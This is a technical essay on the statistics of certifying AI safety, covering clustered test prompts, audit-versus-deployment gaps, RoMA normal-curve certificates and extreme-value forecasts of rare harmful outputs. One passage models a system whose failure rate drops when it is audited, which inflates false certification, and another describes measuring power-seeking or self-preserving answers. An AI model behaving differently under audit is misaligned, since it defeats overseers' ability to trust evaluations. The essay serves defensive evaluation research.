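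Survey statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. Leslie Kish proposed it in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). If each result has variance $p(1-p)$ and any two results in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the number of failures in a group of $m$ has variance

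$$m\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, $D$. Dividing the number of trials by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

The design effect $D$ also determines the false certification rate of a large-sample test that ignores the grouping. By the formula in the previous section, the rate at the limit tends to $\Phi(-1.645/\sqrt D)$ as the number of groups grows. With groups of ten prompts that always fail together, $D=10$ and the rate tends to about 30%. More data of the same kind does not lower it, as with the bursts of weekly incidents.

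Two preprints show how large the design effect can be, although neither concerns safety. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines which people language models name in their answers. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 variants of each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between variants of a rule averaged 0.896, and the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. The last column of the table applies the formula to these cases as a worked example.

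| Case | Group size | Correlation | Design effect | False certification at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 1 | none | 1 | 5% |
| Kaur, first illustration | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 12% |
| Kaur, second illustration | 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 19% |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 25% |
| Prompts that always fail together | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30% |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 0.896 | 40 | 40% |

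The design effect is less reliable for the zero-failure test, which depends on more than the variance. Kaur calls it a first-order heuristic here and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the groups' failure rates follow a beta distribution. With 30 groups of ten, a correlation of 0.1 and a true rate of 1%, substituting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives a false certification rate of 20%, while the beta-binomial model gives 12%. Other distributions of $\theta$ with the same mean and correlation give rates from 6% to 14% (worked example). A tester therefore cannot calculate the false certification rate of a zero-failure test from $\rho$ alone.

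### More trials of the same kind

Adding trials to existing groups soon stops helping. As $m$ grows, the effective size of a group approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$. At the correlation in *Who Gets Named*, the 120 prompts could never be worth more than about 465 independent answers, however many times each was repeated (worked example). The limit can be very low. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when a language model rates the same item ten times, so the ten ratings are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

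Dependence between successive trials has a similar effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability $\lambda$, while the overall failure rate stays at $x$. The probability of a clean run is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

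The trials are independent when $\lambda$ equals the overall failure rate $x$. If $x$ is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 299 trials is 22% when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 73% when $\lambda$ is 0.9 (worked example). When $\lambda$ is 1, every trial repeats the first result, so the probability of seeing no failures is 99% however many trials are run.

Salako and Zhao work out what an assessor should believe if she suspects such dependence. In their example, protection software for a nuclear power plant has a target failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand. The assessor gives 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence in the target consistent with her beliefs. As clean trials accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run becomes evidence of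 a bad system whose results all repeat the first one. Such a system could keep succeeding, whereas any system with independent failures, however rare, would eventually fail.

They prove that this decline occurs whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. But the proof assumes that she gives no probability to the system never failing. Their preliminary results suggest that allowing for that possibility brings the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one, even after many clean trials. In practice, an assessor who cannot rule out a broken failure detector or a run of unrepresentatively easy inputs should investigate those possibilities, because more clean trials cannot exclude them.

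### Finding the groups in safety benchmarks

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for clusters of similar prompts in general benchmarks and in two collections of adversarial prompts, HarmBench and Garak. They converted each prompt into a vector representing its meaning and computed the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. HarmBench's categories scored between 0.61 and 0.66 and Garak's between 0.73 and 0.88. They estimated, using four Garak sets and two small language models, that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

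That factor comes from counting each cluster as one trial, which is too harsh if similarly worded prompts sometimes have different outcomes. It may also be too lenient, since differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness.

Llewellyn and colleagues propose a Bayesian model that infers the clusters and weights them equally. It predicted held-out results better than the standard methods, but it doesn't provide the wider margin that a certificate needs. For one model and one type of attack, the ordinary interval for the attack success rate was 22% to 40%, and the corrected interval was 24% to 28%. The correction narrows the interval because it estimates the average over the clusters in the benchmark, with 25 samples for every prompt. It doesn't account for kinds of attack that are missing from the benchmark.

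Published results often omit the information a reader needs to correct for dependence between trials. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, but can't determine the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user encounters. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found none that reported the dependence between trials.

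### Testing whole groups

A tester who knows the groups can restore the zero-failure test's exact guarantee. She draws 299 groups at random, in proportion to their share of deployment, and runs one randomly chosen prompt from each. Each trial then fails with probability equal to the overall failure rate, and the trials are independent because the groups are. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, however strongly failures within a group are correlated.

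She could also run every prompt in the 299 groups and certify only if none fails. A group is at least as likely to contain a failure as a single prompt drawn from it is to fail, so the level still holds. But she may refuse many more safe systems. If each group contains ten prompts and the results happen to be independent, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 2,990 trials only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for the 299 single prompts (worked example).

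For a test that allows failures, the tester can calculate the failure rate in each group and base her standard error on how much those rates vary. This accounts for the correlation automatically, but it needs many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), another preprint, notes that these standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that benchmarks often draw on only two to ten sources. Corrections for small numbers of groups help, but they still rely on the groups in the sample. If a benchmark has ten sources and the prompts in each source always pass or fail together, a result with no failures rules out only failure rates of about 26% or more at the 5% level, even with thousands of prompts (worked example).

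### When the audit's failure rate differs from deployment's

Even independent trials estimate only the failure rate under test conditions. Kaur points out that a test with no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the two rates, because the failures may occur on inputs that the test almost never samples but users almost always send. She compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but not that they differ from real attacks, for which she found no large public dataset.

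If the difference lies only in the mix of inputs, the tester can sometimes bound it. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, an October 2026 preprint, divides deployment into contexts with fixed failure rates and proves that the overall rates in audit and deployment differ by at most

$$\mathrm{TV}\times(p_{\max}-p_{\min}).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of contexts, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest failure rates among the contexts. As a worked example, with a $\mathrm{TV}$ of 0.1 and failure rates between 1% and 12%, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. A tester with a limit of 5% could therefore allow for the gap by certifying against 3.9%. With a limit of 0.1%, she could not certify this way, because the gap could be larger than the limit itself.

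A developer who chooses the mix can exploit the difference. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight contexts each. In 421 of the deployments, the true failure rate was above the limit. Audits that used the true mix certified those 421 with an average probability of 0.2%. When the developer shifted the declared mix towards easy contexts, that probability rose to 45.7%.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a February 2026 preprint, considers inputs that are rare in the test and common in deployment, such as snow for a self-driving car. Let these inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test and $\delta$ of deployment, and let $L$ be the difference in average loss between them and all other inputs. Srivastava compares two systems that behave identically on everything else. A tester who never samples the rare inputs cannot tell the systems apart,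 so any estimate of deployment risk from $m$ random test inputs has an expected error, for at least one of them, of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

For example, if snow appears in one test drive in 10,000 but in every drive of a particular owner, this is at least $0.23L$ after 1,000 test drives.

About 30,000 test drives give a 95% chance of at least one snowy drive. But the tester also has to record the weather and weight the snowy results by how often snow occurs in deployment, because the plain average over all drives converges to the wrong rate. deVadoss gives a similar example, in which a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 trials certifies this system against a 5% limit 84.9% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 trials almost always does. The certificate is correct for the average user but wrong for the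 1%. Certifying that group separately takes about 312 trials with its members, or about 31,200 trials with randomly chosen users.

Reweighting cannot help if the system fails at a different rate on the same inputs when it is under audit. deVadoss calculates the effect for a hypothetical system with a true failure rate of 6%, where the maximum acceptable rate is 5% and the test's significance level is 2.5%. The system passes if it fails at most 11 of 400 audit trials. If it behaves as it does in deployment, the test falsely certifies it with probability 0.002. If the audit affects its behavior on a trial, the failure rate on that trial drops by 60%, to 2.4%. The probability of false certification rises to 0.087 when half of the trials are affected and to 0.743 when all of them are. These are exact binomial probabilities for assumed rates, not results from a real system.

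Running more trials does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the audit rate more precise. If more than about 28% of the trials are affected, the average audit rate falls below the 5% limit, and the probability of false certification approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. When half of the trials are affected, that probability rises from 8.7% with 400 trials to about 64% with 4,000 (worked example).

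A better analysis of the same results cannot solve this problem either. A second system that fails 2.4% of the time in both audit and deployment is safe, but its audit results have exactly the same distribution as those of the 6% system when every trial is affected. Any test based on those results certifies both systems with the same probability, so a test that falsely certifies the 6% system at most 2.5% of the time also certifies the safe system at most 2.5% of the time. Checks of the binomial model find nothing wrong, because the model fits both sets of results perfectly.

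To fix this, deVadoss proposes drawing the audit at random from deployment traffic. Before the traffic arrives, the auditor secretly selects which $n$ of the next $N$ requests to examine and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection, which nobody else can read and she cannot later change. She judges the selected outcomes afterwards. Because the system has no information about which requests were selected, audited requests fail at the deployment rate, and the probability of false certification returns to 0.002. The method requires an independent judge and outcomes that can still be assessed afterwards. It also exposes users to the system before it is certified.

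Random selection solves the problem of clustered failures as well, at least for the traffic it covers. If $M$ of the $N$ requests fail, the probability that a random selection of $n$ contains no failure is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{M}{N-i}\right)\le\left(1-\frac MN\right)^n ,$$

whether the failures are scattered or all come from one customer. A clean selection of 299 requests therefore certifies, at the 5% level, that fewer than 1% of those $N$ requests failed. Extending the certificate to next month's traffic brings back the assumption about groups. If a few customers send most of the requests, the month's traffic is a sample of only a few customers, and the arrival of a new one can change the failure rate.

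## Normal curves for confidence scores: RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl propose to regulators a certificate that relies on a normal curve fitted to a classifier's confidence scores, instead of the billions of trials needed to count failures directly. In Stage One, a public authority sets the risk limit and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as scratches on a camera lens. In Stage Two, the developer runs two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system receives a certificate if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed the limit. The certificate covers only random faults, not deliberate attacks.

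### From confidence scores to a failure probability

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first tool for image classifiers. These networks give each possible label a confidence between 0 and 1 and answer with the highest. RoMA works on one image at a time:

1. Make many small random changes to the image (1,000 in the main experiments).
2. For each changed image, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. A score above a threshold, 60% in the experiments, counts as a failure.
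3. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores fit a normal curve.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation and run the check again. If the scores fail again, stop without a result.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and report the area of the normal curve beyond the threshold as the probability of failure.

Because of the threshold, a wrong answer with 55% confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is that low.

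Around one test image, 10,000 scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above that mean, so the failure probability is about 4%. Around another image, the scores were not normal, and RoMA applied the Box–Cox formula

$$y=\frac{x^\lambda-1}{\lambda},$$

or $y=\ln x$ when $\lambda=0$. This stretches the scale without changing the order of the scores, so a score exceeds the threshold exactly when the transformed score exceeds the transformed threshold. With $\lambda=0.534$, the threshold of 0.6 becomes $-0.447$. The transformed scores had a mean of $-0.79$ and a standard deviation of 0.092, which puts the threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the mean and the failure probability at about 1 in 10,000. Software picks the $\lambda$ that makes the sample look most normal, and RoMA then repeats the normality check on the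 same sample, so the second check is easier to pass than its nominal setting suggests.

Levy and Katz use a curve because they consider failures too rare to count with a reasonable number of samples. The curve saves many trials if the scores are normal, but RoMA reports the area with no margin for error in the fitted mean and standard deviation. Even with perfectly normal scores, a system exactly at the limit would get an estimate below the limit about half the time.

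### Averaging over many images

A certificate for a whole system has to cover more than one image. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) run RoMA on a sample of images from one category and average the results. They tested a network on 100 images from each of the ten categories in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Aeroplanes had the highest average robustness, at 99.91%, and cats and ships had the lowest, at 99.52%.

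Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin of error. If $n$ independent scores lie between $a$ and $b$, their average exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The expected value here is what the average of RoMA's scores would approach with ever more images. If the normal curve misstates the failure probability around each image, that value is wrong, and the inequality does not account for that error. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative and could keep safe systems from being certified, but it is conservative only about sampling error, which does not offset an error in the curve.

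The gRoMA experiment also assumes normality when it applies the inequality. Each local score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. With that range, 100 images and the chosen margin of five percentage points, the bound is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, which is useless. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz instead set the range at five standard deviations either side of the mean, because a normal variable almost never falls outside it. This narrower range let them report a probability below 0.16% for every category. But if one image in 1,000 fails under every disturbance, a sample of 100 images will include none of them 90% of the time, and the sample's standard deviation will then not reflect those failures (worked example).

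For very small limits, the certificate depends almost entirely on the choice of range. With a range of 0 to 1, certifying a limit of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence takes at least $2.3\times10^{18}$ images, about 500 million times as many trials as the zero-failure test needs. If the tester instead sets the range from the scores, and RoMA's failure probabilities average $5\times10^{-10}$ with a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$, ten images are enough (worked example).

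### The emergency-braking case study

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor. The total risk is approximately

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,P(\text{failure}\mid\varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a type of disturbance and $\omega_i$ is how often the vehicle meets it. The developer runs gRoMA on images containing pedestrians and certifies the system if the bound is at most $10^{-9}$.

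The case study describes these steps but reports no failure rate for any braking system. Levy and Perl call it a structured proof of concept and say that a full validation would need a real deployed system.

The limit is per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if one misread frame could cause a failure, the probability per frame would have to be about $10^{-14}$ or less to guarantee the hourly limit (worked example). The procedure also samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so the average leaves out any image in which the network misses a pedestrian even without a disturbance. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of its undisturbed test images.

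### The comparison with exact counting

Levy and Perl cite *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), in which RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact failure rates. The study compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). Exact Count repeatedly splits the space of possible inputs until each piece contains only safe inputs or only failures, then adds up the sizes of the failing pieces. It finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks, each with two or five inputs.

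| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 2 inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 2 inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 5 inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 5 inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 5 inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

The 1% is therefore an absolute difference. For the network that fails least often, RoMA's estimate is 9% too low in relative terms. One percentage point is also ten million times the braking limit. An estimator that always returned zero would also be within one percentage point of the true rate on any system with a failure rate below 1%.

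The study also included five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Exact Count ran out of time on all five, so RoMA's estimates can't be compared with exact values. The best evidence for RoMA here comes from Marzari and colleagues, who had calculated an interval for each network that contains the true failure rate with at least 99% confidence. RoMA's estimates range from 0.82% to 2.79%, and each falls inside its network's interval. This supports the method, though the intervals are wide. The interval for the 0.82% estimate runs from 0.45% to 5.01%.

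A tester can estimate failure rates like these without a normal curve. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, whatever the true rate (worked example). The comparison shows that the normal curve works tolerably well where counting also works, but it doesn't test the curve's accuracy at a failure rate of one in a billion.

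### Where the scores were not normal

In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images had normally distributed confidence scores before transformation. With the Box–Cox step, RoMA produced a result for 90.48% of the images in one experiment and for 82% of the runs in another, which varied the size of the disturbance. The published averages exclude the rest. As a worked example, if the missing 9.5% of images failed once in 1,000 disturbances, they would add about 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, far more than a strict limit allows.

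Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a small language model, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. When they replaced single characters to imitate typos, the scores were not normally distributed even after transformation.

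The estimates were still accurate. A sentence has a limited number of possible one-character changes, so the researchers could test them all. RoMA had estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the exact figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. However, failures are common at rates of 5% to 6%, so the estimates did not depend on the distant tail of the normal curve.

Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot issue a formal certificate when the normality check fails, and they offer two fallbacks. One is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores become normal, then certify the system for that range and flag the rest as uncertified. They give the example of replacing typing errors with word substitutions. The flag is essential because users will still make typing errors. Narrowing the range also weakens Stage One, which is meant to commit publicly to the disturbances before anyone sees the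 results.

The other fallback, exhaustive counting, needs no assumption about the scores, but Levy and Perl consider it intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. For small networks, it is more practical to bound the failure rate without counting everything. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports guaranteed bounds less than 0.7 percentage points apart for three ACAS Xu networks after an hour on a desktop computer, while exact answers took between 4.5 and 12 hours. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (preprint, April 2026) reports mostly tighter bounds on ACAS Xu than an earlier tool. Such methods need access to the network's internals, which RoMA was designed to do without.

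### Whether a normality check restores the error rate

Levy and Katz claim that the Anderson–Darling test stops the algorithm from treating a non-normal distribution as normal and so "guarantees the soundness" of its scores. They require a p-value above 0.15, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. But the null hypothesis is that the scores are normal, so the check passes a model when data are scarce, which is when a safety test would refuse a certificate.

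Suppose that one score in 10,000 comes from $N(6,1)$ and the rest from $N(0,1)$, and that a score above 5 is a failure. The true risk is

$$0.9999\,P(Z>5)+0.0001\,P(Z>-1)\approx 0.000084,$$

or about 8 in 100,000. Let the limit be 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 misses this rare group 90% of the time and, being truly normal, then passes the check 85% of the time. The fitted curve then puts the risk near 3 in 10 million, far below the limit. The tester falsely certifies the system at least 77% of the time, with the check in place (worked example).

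Samples that contain a bad score often pass as well. One score of 6 among 999 ordinary ones raises the Anderson–Darling statistic by only about 0.1, and a sample fails the check only if the statistic reaches about 0.57. The risk estimated from the fitted curve is still about 5 in 10 million, even though one of the 1,000 trials failed (worked example). RoMA never counts the failures in its sample, so it has no step that would correct this estimate.

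The tester needs 29,956 scores for a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the rare group, and about 35,500 for the same chance of seeing a failure by direct counting. The normality check therefore needs almost as much data as the count it was meant to replace.

A better check would not help. Take any normal distribution $G$ with negligible risk, and suppose that a share $p_0$ of trials instead come from a group that always fails. The mixture is unsafe, but a sample of $n$ misses the failing group with probability $(1-p_0)^n$ and is then an ordinary sample from $G$. So for every procedure, whatever checks it includes,

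$$P(\text{certify}\mid\text{mixture})\ \ge\ (1-p_0)^n\,P(\text{certify}\mid G).$$

If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the tester has 1,000 scores, a procedure that falsely certifies the mixture at most 5% of the time can certify the perfectly normal system at most 5.05% of the time. To certify the normal system 80% of the time, she needs about 277,000 scores, not many fewer than the 299,572 that the zero-failure test needs (worked example). She can do better only if she has some other reason to rule out a rare failing group, such as knowledge of how the network responds between the sampled points.

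Such groups are a realistic concern for neural networks. Levy and Perl describe narrow regions of catastrophic failure as a common anomaly in large models, and acknowledge that the method will falsely certify an unsafe system if the sampling misses one.

Statisticians have reached mixed conclusions about checking a model before using it. *Against normality testing* (2023) points out that the p-value falls both as the data depart further from normality and as the sample grows, so it cannot distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. Confidence scores can never be exactly normal because they cannot exceed 1, so a large enough sample will fail the check even if the departure is trivial. Levy and Katz suggest a larger sample as one option after a failed check, but if the scores are not normal, a larger sample makes failure more likely. Hennig, in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical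 Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), adds that passing a check can bias the later analysis, because data selected for looking normal no longer follow the assumed model.

Two papers offer some support for preliminary checks, but neither makes RoMA's certificate reliable. *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion* (2019) quotes an earlier finding that preliminary normality tests are formally incorrect but do little harm in practice. However, much of the research on preliminary checks concerns comparisons of averages, which tolerate non-normal data far better than estimates of distant tail probabilities do. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) proves that, in large samples, certain checks introduce no bias when the model is valid, but in the mixture above the model is invalid and still passes. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) attributes much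 of the pessimism about such checks to their design, since few target the violations that would change the conclusion. For RoMA, that violation is a rare group beyond the threshold, and the direct way to look for it is to count failures.

### What RoMA can still do

RoMA suits an outside assessor because it needs no access to a network's internals, runs in minutes and stops when its check fails. It is also useful for finding weak spots at ordinary failure rates. Levy and Katz estimated failure probabilities of 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks, a difference that a single score for the whole network would hide. Stage One does not depend on the normal curve, so an authority could fix the limit and the disturbances as Levy and Perl propose, then require a different test in Stage Two. Levy and Perl list distribution-free methods among their priorities for future work.

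Counting may also be more practical than Levy and Katz suggest. In one experiment, they ran 1,000 disturbances on each of 10,000 images in 37 minutes. At that speed, the 299,572 trials needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 around a single image would take about a minute, and the three billion needed for a limit of one in a billion would take about eight days (worked example). A braking system's larger images would take longer. For a whole category, photographs are scarcer than computing time, because repeated disturbances of one image are not independent trials of the category. The zero-failure test at 1 in 100,000 would need 299,572 separately drawn images, but the CIFAR10 test set has only 10,000.

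## Extrapolating to rare harmful outputs with extreme value theory

An evaluator may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. The worst query in deployment will probably be worse than any in the test, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. RoMA extrapolates from a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, uses only the highest scores, because the middle of a distribution may reveal little about its tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They present their forecasts as information for release decisions, not as a hypothesis test. But an evaluator who approves a system because its forecast falls below a limit is running a test with a false certification rate.

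### The Gumbel-tail forecast

A language model's reply to the same query varies between attempts, so a query that it nearly always refuses may still occasionally draw a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, $p$, as the probability that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two queries that the model refused in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, but a count of failures does not distinguish them.

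Their method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Estimate $p$ for each of $m$ test queries and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and can take any value.
2. Let $S(\psi)$ be the survival function, the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Assume that among high scores its logarithm is a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, with $a$ negative.
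3. Fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores, taking the share of queries at or above the $i$-th highest score to be about $i/m$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$. The score there, $\psi_n=(\log n+b)/(-a)$, is the forecast for the highest score among $n$ queries. Convert it back into a probability, $p_n$.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes the same proportional drop for each further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast for the worst of a million queries is then about $10^{-1.19}$, or 6.5%. This forecast is sensitive to the scores used to fit the line. If the one-in-1,000 figure were $10^{-4.5}$ instead,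 it would be 1.3%.

The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which is the closest of the three to the rate of harm that a certificate limits. The other is the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of $n$ queries once. Aggregate risk can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability. A million queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100,000 each are almost certain to produce a harmful reply (worked example).

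### The forecasting record

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance or agent, they generated 100,000 queries using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing. They then computed the probability that each of four Claude models would answer a query with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling might take thousands of replies. However, it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

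They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, much as RoMA does. They call this the log-normal method because it treats $-\log p$ as log-normal. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

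| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method does better in every row, which is good evidence for fitting the tail separately, but its errors are still large for a safety test. In the first row, 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with larger evaluation sets. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten.

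Underestimates are the dangerous errors for certification. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query's elicitation probability in 34% of the forecasts about dangerous information, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what an attacker would experience, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked each reply for a key term. The method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the method predicted a value above 50% in 75% of cases.

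These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, because checking a forecast requires a deployment-sized set of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and we can't infer from the first three that the line stays straight over the rest.

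### The conditions behind the straight line

Extreme value theory starts from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the highest of $n$ independent scores from one distribution. If the distribution of this highest score, shifted and rescaled as $n$ grows, converges to a limit that is not a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers tails that fall off roughly exponentially or somewhat faster, along with some slower ones such as the lognormal. The Fréchet family covers power-law tails, and the Weibull family covers many distributions with a finite upper bound. The theorem does not determine which family applies to a given model.

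Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family by analogy with scaling laws for training, in which the log of a model's average loss falls steadily with the log of computing power. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect the score $\psi$ to rise steadily with $\log n$. They present this argument as intuition and list testing the fit of each family among possible improvements.

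Membership of the Gumbel family guarantees less than a straight tail. It means that for some scale $\sigma(t)$ and every fixed $x$,

$$\frac{S\big(t+x\,\sigma(t)\big)}{S(t)}\longrightarrow e^{-x}$$

as $t$ moves towards the top of the distribution. The logarithm of $S$ therefore becomes straight over a limited stretch beyond $t$, provided that $t$ is far enough out. A tester who starts from a fixed $t$ and extends the line indefinitely has no such guarantee.

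Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, show that under conditions of this kind the error in extrapolating the tail shrinks to zero as the starting point moves further into the tail. How far one can extrapolate depends on a second-order condition, which describes how quickly the tail approaches its limiting shape. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, but *Another look at Second order condition in Extreme Value Theory* (2014) shows that some do not. A tester cannot verify a condition about limiting behaviour from a finite sample, so she has to assume it.

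Where its assumptions hold, extrapolation has a clear advantage over reading off the highest scores. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) illustrates that sample quantiles are strongly biased when fewer than one observation is expected beyond the quantile, while extrapolated quantiles remain roughly unbiased. But this is evidence about an estimate's accuracy, and the theory offers only large-sample guarantees.

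### When more data helps

If scores follow a Pareto distribution with index 2, then $S(x)=x^{-2}$ for $x\ge1$, and one query in $n$ scores above $\sqrt n$. This threshold is 10 for one query in 100, about 31.6 for one in 1,000, and 1,000 for one in a million. On a plot of the threshold against $\log n$, a straight line through the first two points rises by 21.6 for each tenfold increase in $n$. At one in a million, the line reaches 96.5, less than a tenth of the true value.

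The error in the rate is even larger. If a failure is any score above 96.5, the line implies one failure in a million queries, but the true rate is about one in 9,300, or 107 times as high (worked example).

Suppose the tester gathers 100 times as many scores, fits her line to the one-in-10,000 and one-in-100,000 points, and again extrapolates by a factor of 1,000. The table shows each forecast as a share of the true value, for an exponential tail and three other tails (worked example).

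| Tail of the scores | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in $10^6$ | From 1 in $10^5$ to 1 in $10^8$ | From 1 in $10^{10}$ to 1 in $10^{13}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
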